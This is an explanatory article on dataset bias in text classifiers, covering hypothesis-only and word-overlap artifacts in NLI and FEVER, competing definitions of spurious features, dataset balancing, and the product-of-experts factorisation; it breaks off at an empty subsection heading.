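# Task-relevant and biased features in text classifiers: the conditional-independence assumption and where it fails

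## Text classifiers, dataset bias and conditional independence

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, favourable and unfavourable reviews, or claims that the evidence supports and claims that it refutes. Almost all modern classifiers learn from examples. People label a collection of texts, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit those labels. Dataset bias refers to regularities that help predict the labels in one collection but not in texts from elsewhere. A classifier that learns these regularities scores well on test examples from the same collection and badly on other texts. Since about 2019, researchers have developed debiasing methods that try to separate the influence of these regularities from that of everything else in the text. Most of these methods assume conditional independence given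 the label.

A text classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of each label y given a text x. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. This average is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the label frequencies in the data. If 90% of the training texts with a certain word have the same label, and nothing else in those texts is easy to use, the best available output is 0.9 for that label whenever the word occurs, regardless of why the word and the label occur together.

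The reason a feature predicts the label matters once the classifier is deployed. The training distribution is the joint distribution of texts and labels that produced the training data. The task distribution is the joint distribution of texts and correct labels on which the classifier is meant to work. Suppose a firm trains a complaints filter on a year of emails, and most complaints that year came through a web form that inserted "Ref:" in the subject line. Every training label is correct, but "Ref:" predicts a complaint only while the form stays in use. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) uses the common term "shortcut" for a feature like this, which predicts the label in training but may not when the data shift in deployment.

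### Natural language inference and its two standard biases

Much of the research has used the task of natural language inference (NLI). The system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical premise with one hypothesis of each kind. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock." It is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", which may or may not be true. It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

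The set comes from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) describe in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. About 2,500 paid workers read photo captions, without the photos, and wrote three sentences for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. This gave 570,152 caption-sentence pairs, with the three labels in nearly equal numbers. Four more workers relabelled about a tenth of the pairs, and in 98% of these at least three of the five labels agreed. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes MultiNLI (MNLI), which was built by nearly the same procedure. Its 433,000 pairs take their premises from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Only five of the genres appear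 in the training set. Test pairs from those five form the "matched" set, and test pairs from the other five form the "mismatched" set.

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should contain little information about the label, but in 2018 two groups found that it contains a good deal. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which treats a text as an unordered bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses only. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gets 34.3%. On MNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, against about 35% for guessing. Accuracy was only slightly lower on the mismatched set, which contains new genres, presumably because similar workers with similar instructions wrote the hypotheses in all ten genres. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language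 Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a neural version of the test on ten NLI datasets and did better than guessing the most common label on six, with 69% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

Much of the signal comes from negation. Many workers wrote false sentences about a photo by denying something in the caption, which is a quick way to do it. Among the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, all 52 with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 84% of those with "no". The figure for "sleeping" was 88%, since a sleeping person is doing none of the things that captions describe. Some habits may come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the example entailment for a caption about two dogs running through a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" were later found to be among the five words most strongly tied to entailment. In MNLI, the imbalance leaves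 very few examples of some combinations. The training split in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) has 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 are entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The problem also occurs when language models write the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting (2024) had three language models write SNLI-style hypotheses, and hypothesis-only classifiers reached 86–96% accuracy.

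Deleting the examples that contain a clue can create a new clue. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed pairs and becomes a clue to those labels. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the distribution of the sample, not in any single example. They also split the test sets into "Easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best full NLI system they tried scored 93.4% on Easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on Hard ones. The gap suggests that the full system also relies on the clues, though Hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons.

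The other standard bias is word overlap, for which the evidence is more direct. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted such pairs in the MNLI training set and found that 2,158 were entailments and 261 were not. The rule "full overlap means entailment" is therefore right for about 89% of these pairs. Half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"), so a classifier can handle them with a second crude rule and keep the first.

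McCoy and colleagues then built a test set, HANS, in which word overlap does not predict the label. They made 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs by filling 30 templates with words from a controlled vocabulary. Every word of every hypothesis occurs in its premise, and half the pairs are entailments. "The lawyer was advised by the actor" entails "The actor advised the lawyer", while "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctors". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the team often found it unclear whether a pair was neutral or contradictory. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, then a leading pretrained language model, got nearly all the entailments right. On the non-entailments they mostly scored below 10%, where chance is 50%. BERT got 0% on sentences with subject and object swapped. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than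 MNLI, but their accuracy was similar on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%).

When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of MNLI's size, to the training data, the models did very well on HANS, apart from one that could not represent word order. So most of these models could learn the distinction HANS tests, but little in MNLI required it. HANS remains a diagnostic, since no natural source of text has its proportions.

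These results describe the classifiers of 2018 and 2019, but the cues still help current systems. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all nouns from newly written pairs. After the deletion, eight large language models kept more of their performance on pairs in MNLI's style than on pairs without its cues.

### Fact verification: FEVER and FEVER-Symmetric

Fact verification resembles NLI, with a claim in place of the hypothesis and retrieved evidence in place of the premise. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built the main dataset, *FEVER*, by having annotators turn Wikipedia sentences into short claims and then alter the claims in six ways, including negation. Annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled the 185,445 claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim except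 by adding "not", so the team redesigned the interface to discourage this.

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in FEVER's training claims are in refuted claims, although refuted claims make up only a fifth of the training set. A BERT classifier given only the claim, without the evidence, reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The label proportions also shift, from 55% supported claims in the training set to equal numbers of each label in the development and test sets.

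To remove the clue, Schuster and colleagues wrote a second pair for each of 239 original pairs, with the same label and the opposite fact, and then crossed the two. One of their examples gives this grid:

| | Evidence: "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons." | Evidence: "He played for the Giants and no other team." |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers." | Refuted (original pair) | Supported |
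| Claim: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers." | Supported | Refuted (new pair) |

FEVER-Symmetric contains 956 pairs in which each claim and each piece of evidence appears once with each label, so each label has a probability of exactly 0.5 given any phrase in either. BERT with access to the evidence scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims of the ordinary development set and 58.3% on the newly written pairs.

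Two standard pairings of a biased training set and a test set where the bias no longer predicts the label are MNLI with HANS and FEVER with its Symmetric version. For example, *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) treats the overlap heuristics as the biased features of MNLI and the claim alone as the biased feature of FEVER.

### Independence and conditional independence

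Two features a and b are independent if knowing one does not change the probability of the other: p(a|b) = p(a). They are conditionally independent given the label y if the same holds among texts with the same label: p(a|b, y) = p(a|y) for every y. Equivalently, p(a, b|y) = p(a|y) p(b|y).

Neither property implies the other. The table below shows two invented corpora of 200 sentence pairs each. The two features are whether the hypothesis contains a negation word and whether it contains an antonym of a word in the premise, such as "closed" for "open".

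| Negation word | Antonym | A: contradiction | A: entailment | B: contradiction | B: entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 20 | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| yes | no | 20 | 9 | 50 | 0 |
| no | yes | 30 | 9 | 50 | 0 |
| no | no | 30 | 81 | 0 | 50 |

In corpus A, an antonym occurs in 21 of the 50 pairs with a negation word (42%) and in 39 of the 150 pairs without one (26%), so the features are dependent. Within each label, however, they are independent. An antonym occurs in 50% of contradictions and 10% of entailments, whether or not the pair has a negation word. The features are correlated in the corpus as a whole only because both are more common in contradictions.

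Corpus B is the reverse case. Its premises all resemble "The door is open." The hypotheses "The door is closed" and "The door is not open" contradict that premise, while "The door is not closed" follows from it. Over the whole corpus, the antonym rate is 50% with or without a negation word, so the features are independent. They are dependent among contradictions, where a hypothesis contains an antonym exactly when it has no negation word.

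NLI partly resembles corpus B. The training method in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) assumes that premise and hypothesis are independent random draws when the label is unknown. This is an idealisation, since SNLI's workers read the captions before writing the hypotheses. If the label is known to be entailment, the two sentences constrain each other tightly.

For debiasing, let x^b be the biased features of a text, such as its negation words, and let x^g be the task-relevant features, whose relation to the label is the same in training and in the task. The assumption is p(x^g|x^b, y) = p(x^g|y), which means that among texts with the same label, the biased features carry no further information about the task-relevant ones.

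### Naive Bayes and repeated evidence

The oldest use of this assumption in text classification is the naive Bayes classifier, which treats all features f₁, …, fₙ as independent given the label. Bayes' rule then reduces to a product:

p(y|f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ p(y) · p(f₁|y) · … · p(fₙ|y)

Each factor comes from a simple count. In corpus A the labels are equally common, so the odds of contradiction start at 1:1. A negation word occurs in 40% of contradictions and 10% of entailments, so finding one multiplies the odds by 4. An antonym occurs in 50% of contradictions and 10% of entailments, so finding one multiplies the odds by 5. A pair with both gets odds of 20:1, the same ratio as in the top row of the table.

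Alavi analyses a model in which every feature is independent of the others given the label. Evidence from independent features multiplies, so its logarithms add, and the ideal classifier sums one term per feature, log(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the probability that the feature agrees with the label. A feature that agrees 95% of the time contributes 2.9 and one that agrees 60% of the time contributes 0.4, so it takes eight of the weaker features to outweigh one of the stronger. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) applies the same multiplication to just two parts of a text, biased and unbiased, in a debiasing technique called product-of-experts training.

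Multiplication overcounts when two features repeat the same evidence. A FEVER claim with the words "did not have" contains both "did not" and "not have", and both phrases are among the ten most strongly associated with refuted claims. In corpus A, the negation word alone justifies odds of 4:1, or a probability of 0.8. If a second feature occurs exactly when the first does, it adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies by 4 again and gets 16:1, or 0.94. A third copy raises the probability to 0.98. The predicted label often stays the same, because it depends only on which class is more probable, but it can change. If other evidence favors entailment by 10:1, the classifier predicts entailment when it counts the negation word once, but not when it counts it twice.

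Naive Bayes fails worse on Corpus B. The two features together determine the label, but each feature on its own is equally common in both classes, so naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 1 for each feature and gives every pair a probability of 0.5.

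## How a biased feature is defined

A negation word in an SNLI hypothesis is easy to identify as a biased feature, because the label describes the relation between the hypothesis and the premise. Biased features are harder to identify in ordinary reviews. In "The pizza was amazing" and "The pizza was not amazing", the words "pizza", "amazing" and "not" may all predict the rating, and researchers disagree about which are biased features.

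Correlations of this kind occur in real review collections. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, had ChatGPT tag reviews by topic and found that Yelp reviews that mention food are mostly positive. Classifiers pick up such imbalances. In IMDB film reviews, where mentions of music lean positive, such a mention affected a fine-tuned model's accuracy 12 points more favourably on positive reviews than on negative ones. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, found more negations in negative reviews than in positive ones in every dataset they tried, with almost twice as many per sentence on Yelp. Even "amazing" is a less reliable sign of a positive review than it looks, because it is one of the 20 positive words that most often come straight after a negation in negative Yelp reviews.

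A correlation that a classifier should not use is usually called "spurious". In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. Machine-learning papers use the word more loosely, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) sorted 287 papers by their reasons for calling a correlation spurious, counting a paper more than once if it gave several. In 44% of the papers, a reason was that the correlation does not generalise, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it is harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Only 4% relied on a causal definition.

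### A relation that changes between training and test

Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, give a formal version of the idea that a biased feature stops working outside the training data. They divide what a classifier can use into "signal" and "bias", which correspond to x^g and x^b, and compare the training distribution with the test distribution. In ordinary in-distribution testing, the joint distribution of x^g, x^b and y is the same in both. In cross-domain generalisation, x^b itself becomes more or less common. All the training photographs of frogs and birds might be taken in the wild, for example, and all the test photographs indoors. In cross-bias generalisation, x^b is as common as before but goes with different labels. The training photographs have frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, and the test photographs have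 birds in swamps and frogs in the sky. In symbols, x^b and y are dependent in training, and

p_train(x^b) = p_test(x^b), but p_train(x^b, y) ≠ p_test(x^b, y)

Suppose that in both the training and test sets, half of the reviews mention pizza and half are positive. In training, 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 80% of the others are negative. In the test set, both figures are 50%. A classifier that uses only the word "pizza" is right 80% of the time in training and 50% in the test set. HANS matches this definition only loosely, because the frequency of the biased feature changes along with its relation to the label. Every HANS pair has full word overlap, but very few MNLI pairs do.

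Under this definition, "pizza" is biased if the classifier will be used on reviews by people who like pizza less than the reviewers in the training data. "Amazing" is probably not biased, since it is hard to imagine reviewers who use it mainly for bad food. Whether "not" is biased depends on the datasets. Aithal and Tan found nearly twice as many negations in negative reviews as in positive ones on Yelp, on TripAdvisor and in peer reviews of research papers, but a smaller difference in film reviews. "Not" would therefore be biased for a classifier trained on restaurant reviews and used on film reviews, because its relation to the label changes.

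Bahng and colleagues avoid this result by adding the condition that intervening on x^b should not change y. A frog moved to the desert is still a frog, but a review that loses its "not" may no longer be negative. This condition is causal and does not follow from comparing distributions. The causal condition and the distributional test can also conflict in the other direction. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations introduced by a particular dataset from those that already exist in the true data distribution. If people everywhere like pizza, the word "pizza" will predict good ratings wherever the classifier is used. It is then useful evidence by the distributional test, although it has no effect on whether a review is favourable.

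The distributional test also needs a particular test distribution. Bell and Wang found that papers rarely specify which distributions a correlation must generalise to. It cannot be required to hold in all of them, because every correlation fails in some distribution.

*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* defines spurious features using an ideal distribution, in which every combination of label and spurious attribute is equally common. The robust features are the smallest summary of the text that keeps everything useful for predicting the label under that distribution. A learned representation contains spurious features if the robust ones do not fully determine it. By this standard, negation is spurious in natural language inference, since "Don't worry" and "Be calm" mean the same and only one has a negation. But the same argument would make "amazing" spurious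 in a review, because the reviewer could have written "superb". The definition works better for a classifier's whole internal representation than for single words. It also does not specify which attributes the ideal distribution should balance.

### Every single-word correlation

A common view is that some words, such as "amazing", have a genuine connection with the label, while others, such as "pizza", have only a spurious one. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", which correlates with positive film reviews but does not itself express approval.

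Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, reject the distinction between task-relevant and biased features. They argue that in a language-understanding task every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive sentiment. "Amazing" can be negated, sarcastic or about something else, so a competent reader works out the sentiment from the combination of words. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y|x_i) = 0.5 for every feature x_i, where x_i = 1 if, say, a certain word is present.

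Real datasets depart from this, and Gardner and colleagues model the departure as rejection sampling. A person who is building a dataset draws a text from a distribution in which the competency condition holds. If the text contains "amazing" and its label is negative, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Half of the drawn texts with "amazing" are positive, and the person keeps all of these. The other half are negative, and the person keeps a fraction 1 − r of them. The share of positive texts among those kept is therefore

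p(y = 1|x_i = 1) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r)) = 1/(2 − r)

The replacement draws make "amazing" rarer in the dataset but do not change this share. With r = 0 the share is 0.5, with r = 0.5 it is 0.667, and as r approaches 1 it approaches 1. Collecting more data the same way does not bring it back to 0.5. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome is similar when people write datasets, not that people follow this procedure.

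To detect such a bias, they use a one-sided z-test. If a word occurs n times and a fraction p̂ of those occurrences have a given label, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p₀ is the fraction expected without bias. For two labels p₀ is 0.5. If p̂ equals its expected value of 1/(2 − r), the formula simplifies to z = √n · r/(2 − r). Take r = 0.1, so that the person discards one in ten negative texts with "amazing". The share of positive texts is then 1/1.9, or 0.526, and z = √n/19. After 100 occurrences z is only 0.5, which is well within chance. It reaches 3 when √n is 57, at about 3,250 occurrences. With r = 0.5, 81 occurrences are enough.

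Larger datasets therefore contain more words with a detectable bias, even if their writers have the same habits. However, a detectable bias may be small. With r = 0.1, the presence of "amazing" multiplies the odds of a positive label by only 1.11.

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on every word in SNLI, which has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. They divided a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary to make even one false positive unlikely across all the tests. This sets the threshold at about z = 5. A word that occurs 100 times crosses it if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. Far more words crossed the threshold than earlier analyses had suggested. Those analyses ranked words only by the strength of their association with a label, which favors words like "nobody" and "sleeping". The test also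 detects common words with a slight imbalance between labels. "For" and "to" have the two highest scores for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

Gardner and colleagues then checked whether models use these weaker clues. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest, and gave each word to a fine-tuned model as the entire premise or hypothesis, with the other left empty. A model trained on SNLI gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For a model trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. As they acknowledge, the inputs were very unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently inside a full sentence.

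Under this definition, all three words in the pizza review are spurious if they predict the rating at all. The evidence supports part of the argument about "amazing". Aithal and Tan found that negative reviews contain more positive words than negative words in every dataset. In those reviews, their classifiers judged 65% of the sentences with positive words to be negative. But this shows only that p(positive|"amazing") is below 1. The requirement that it be exactly 0.5 is a stipulation about what a test of understanding should be like. Gardner and colleagues come close to saying this when they describe the correlation as useful to someone who wants an accurate review classifier, but a distraction to someone who wants a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

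### Counterfactual invariance

A third definition asks what would happen if one thing about the text were different. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the informal tests that engineers run on classifiers, such as changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" to see whether the predicted sentiment moves. Let Z be an attribute that should not matter, such as the kind of food, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z, with all else fixed. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

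f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

apart from cases that have probability zero. This is a condition on each individual text. Equal average scores for pizza and sushi reviews would not satisfy it if the score of some particular review changed with the dish.

X(z) can differ from the original text by more than one word. If the reviewer had eaten sushi, the review might also have said "fresh" instead of "crispy". Veitch and colleagues point out that ordinary data cannot confirm that a classifier is invariant, because nobody observes this other review. They look instead for statistical patterns that an invariant classifier must show. Which patterns it must show depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

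Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the correct label counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label. On this view, a feature is biased if it predicts the label in the training data even though the label is invariant to it. "Pizza" is then biased, because replacing it with "movie" in "The pizza was amazing" leaves the sentence just as favourable. "Amazing" is not biased, because replacing it with "greasy" turns the praise into a complaint. Nor is the word "not" biased, because removing it reverses the judgement. However, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) stress in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that a model should not rely on "not" alone.

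Whether a feature counts as biased depends on the classifier's purpose. Veitch and colleagues give the example of using a film's genre to predict a review's sentiment, which may or may not be reasonable for a given application. Someone forecasting star ratings may want to use the genre, but someone who wants to know what the reviewer wrote about the film will not.

### Eisenstein's grammar

Eisenstein uses a small artificial language to compare the counterfactual-invariance definition with that of Gardner and colleagues. Every sentence in the language has a noun phrase, a verb phrase like "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective phrase. A probabilistic grammar (a set of rewriting rules, each with a probability) generates the sentences in two steps.

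The first step is to choose a dish and a sentiment. Positive sentences about pizza and negative sentences about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4. Negative sentences about pizza and positive sentences about sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. The parameter α runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly the reviewers prefer pizza to sushi.

The second step chooses the wording. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a favourable adjective ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise a negated verb and an unfavourable adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective ("was disappointing") with probability β₋, and otherwise a negated verb and a favourable adjective ("wasn't delicious"). The sentiment label depends only on the verb and the adjective. If it always matches the sentiment from the first step, then

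p(positive|pizza) = (1 + α)/2

p(positive|negated verb) = (1 − β₊)/(2 − β₊ − β₋)

p(positive|favourable adjective) = β₊/(1 + β₊ − β₋)

The table gives these probabilities for some example settings. In the first row, the reviewers prefer pizza, and they negate the verb in 5% of positive sentences and 20% of negative ones.

| α | β₊ | β₋ | Positive, given pizza | Positive, given a negated verb | Positive, given a favourable adjective |
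|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, "pizza" predicts the label even though changing the dish never changes the label, so a counterfactually invariant feature can still be informative. In the last row, no single feature predicts the label, but removing a negation or reversing an adjective flips it every time. A feature can therefore be uninformative on its own even though the label depends on it, as in corpus B.

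The middle rows show how hard it is to meet the competency condition. The dish is uninformative if reviewers have no preference, which only requires α = 0. The verb is uninformative when β₊ = β₋, meaning that positive and negative reviewers negate equally often. The adjective is uninformative only when β₊ = 1 − β₋. If 95% of positive sentences use a plain verb and a favourable adjective, this requires 95% of negative sentences to use a negated verb and a favourable adjective, as in "wasn't delicious". Making the verb uninformative also raises the adjective's figure from 0.83 to 0.95. Both are uninformative only when speakers negate exactly half of all their sentences. Gardner and colleagues attribute single-word correlations to bias and priming in the people who make datasets, but in this grammar the correlations arise without anything normally called bias. A larger grammar adds more such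 conditions, so Eisenstein expects hardly any realistic data to meet them all.

Eisenstein also connects the causal definition to changes between training and test data. How often people praise pizza can easily differ between groups of reviewers, while the meaning of "delicious" rarely changes. Correlations without a causal basis are therefore the most likely to fail on a new group. The connection is imperfect because β₊ and β₋ are also frequencies and can change as easily as α. A classifier that treats every "not" as mild evidence of a complaint will do worse on reviews by people who often write "not bad".

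Neither definition distinguishes "not" from "amazing". In the grammar, changing either word can change the label, and balancing the data can make either one uninformative. Many people would still want a classifier to associate sentiment with the adjective and to treat the negation as reversing it. Eisenstein suggests that considering many tasks at once might provide a reason to single out "not", given a preference for each feature to directly inform only a few labels.

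The grammar also determines whether the features are conditionally independent given the label. Once the sentiment is fixed, the choice between pizza and sushi does not affect the rest of the sentence, so the assumption holds with "pizza" as x^b. It fails with negation as x^b and the adjective as x^g, because in positive sentences a negated verb always comes with an unfavourable adjective and a plain verb with a favourable one.

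### Whether to balance the correlations away

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing training data until no single word correlates with a label is neither attainable nor desirable, even though it is the obvious remedy if all such correlations are spurious. Their example of too little balancing is a training set of four reviews, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition, but a model can still get every review right by memorising word pairs. It will then call "not very good" positive, because that phrase contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" on its own.

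One could go on to balance word pairs, then triples, and so on. But if the longest text has n words, balancing every combination of up to n words makes each complete text occur equally often with each label, which leaves nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all spurious correlations and still leave enough to learn from.

In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) weighted the training examples in real datasets to try to make each common word occur equally often with every label. In SNLI this involved 3,866 words. The average deviation from an even split fell from 0.057 to 0.040 in SNLI and from 0.154 to 0.047 in a dataset of duplicate questions. But word pairs became less balanced. In a random sample of 200 pairs, the average deviation rose from 0.059 to 0.122 in SNLI and from 0.215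 to 0.224 in the duplicate questions. On MNLI, where single words were already close to balanced, the method made them less balanced.

Models trained on the reweighted SNLI and duplicate-question data were still clearly more accurate when a word appeared with its usual label than when it did not. The word pairs may be one reason. Another is that reweighting adds no new examples. "Nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and 13 other pairs in the SNLI training set. To give each label a third of the total weight, each of those 13 pairs would need about 364 times the weight of a contradiction, and the training set would still contain only 13 examples of "nobody" without a contradiction.

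People can also edit texts and relabel them. Gardner and colleagues show that these edits remove correlations between single words and labels if they change the label half the time and the edits to different words are independent. In one set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the label at a median rate of 43% per word, and almost all the correlations disappeared from the edited questions. In a set of film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the correlations were about as strong as before. Gardner and colleagues consider the independence assumption unrealistic for human edits and treat the 50% figure as a guideline.

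Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing is undesirable because models need defaults. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with whatever is usually true. For example, the best answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" depends on the year, but a reader who sees no year assumes the present. A model trained on data with every such association balanced out would have no default to use. They would rather train models on more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, so that the models learn when a default does not apply. They make an exception for social stereotypes, because those defaults are themselves harmful.

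Defaults can also make a model overconfident. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three interpretation methods each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest that a model should be able to abstain or ask the user in such cases.

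Much of this disagreement disappears if training sets and test sets serve different purposes. A balanced test set can show whether a model interprets "not very good" correctly, and testing doesn't remove any useful defaults the model has learned. Schwartz and Stanovsky's objections apply mainly to balancing training sets, though they accept that doing so can remove some harmful correlations.

### What an analyst must know beforehand

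Gardner and colleagues' definition requires the least prior knowledge. An analyst can find every suspicious word by counting, without knowing where the classifier will be used or why the word and the label go together. The analyst must still decide what counts as a single feature, which Gardner and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. Counting single words, for example, would miss the phrase "very good". Counts also cannot distinguish "pizza" from "amazing" when both correlate with the label, even though only "amazing" expresses sentiment.

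Counterfactual invariance requires causal knowledge of the task, such as whether a review's sentiment would have been different if the dish, the director or the genre had been different. Eisenstein doubts that anyone can write a complete causal model of a language, but a partial one is often enough. For example, we can know that a film review's sentiment should not depend on which actors it names without having a theory of English.

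Applying the cross-bias definition requires some knowledge of the task distribution. An analyst with labelled texts from that distribution can compare p(y|x_i) there and in training, but otherwise has to predict which relations between features and labels will change. The x^b of debiasing methods is biased in this sense, and Bahng and colleagues list what else different methods require. Some require a way to separate x^b from x^g, some a way to produce new examples with a chosen x^b, and some the value of x^b for each training example. Others require only a type of model that can learn little except x^b, such as a bag-of-words classifier for NLI.

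An analyst could apply all three kinds of knowledge in turn to a new collection of restaurant reviews. A z-test would probably flag "amazing", "not" and "pizza". The analyst would then remove "amazing" and "not" from the list, judging that they change a review's sentiment. Whether to treat "pizza" as a biased feature would depend on who will write the reviews the classifier has to sort.

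## The factorisation and what it assumes

Suppose the analyst of restaurant reviews decides that "pizza" is a biased feature. Clark and colleagues note that it is usually impossible to remove x^b from the training texts while keeping everything else. Deleting "pizza" from a review still leaves "crust" and "mozzarella", and deleting "not" from a hypothesis changes its meaning. The analyst can, however, estimate p(y|x) from whole texts and p(y|x^b) from the biased features alone. The factorisation relates these two quantities to p(y|x^g), the quantity the analyst wants.

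### The derivation

Clark and colleagues derive the factorisation in five lines:

(1) p(y|x) = p(y|x^b, x^g)

(2) ∝ p(y|x^g) · p(x^b|y, x^g)

(3) = p(y|x^g) · p(x^b|y)

(4) = p(y|x^g) · p(y|x^b) · p(x^b) / p(y)

(5) ∝ p(y|x^g) · p(y|x^b) / p(y)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". Rescaling the results to sum to 1 removes this factor.

Line 1 replaces the text with its two parts. Line 2 applies Bayes' rule with x^g held fixed and drops the denominator p(x^b|x^g), which does not depend on y. Line 3 is the only step that uses conditional independence. It replaces the frequency of x^b among texts that have both label y and task-relevant features x^g with its frequency among all texts with label y. Line 4 applies Bayes' rule again, to p(x^b|y), and line 5 drops p(x^b), which is the same for every label. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues,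 2021) holds x^b fixed first and arrives at the same formula, since the assumption is symmetric in the two parts.

For two classes, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) gives the formula in log odds, with logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)):

logit p(y|x) = logit p(y|x^g) + logit p(y|x^b) − logit p(y)

Each of the first two terms already includes the prior p(y), so the formula subtracts it once.

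A product of experts is a normalised product of several models' probabilities. In *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied* (Hinton and Teh, 2001), the experts assign probabilities to data such as images, and normalising their product means summing over every possible image. In a classifier, the sum has only one term per label, so normalising takes little compute.

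### An example with two classes

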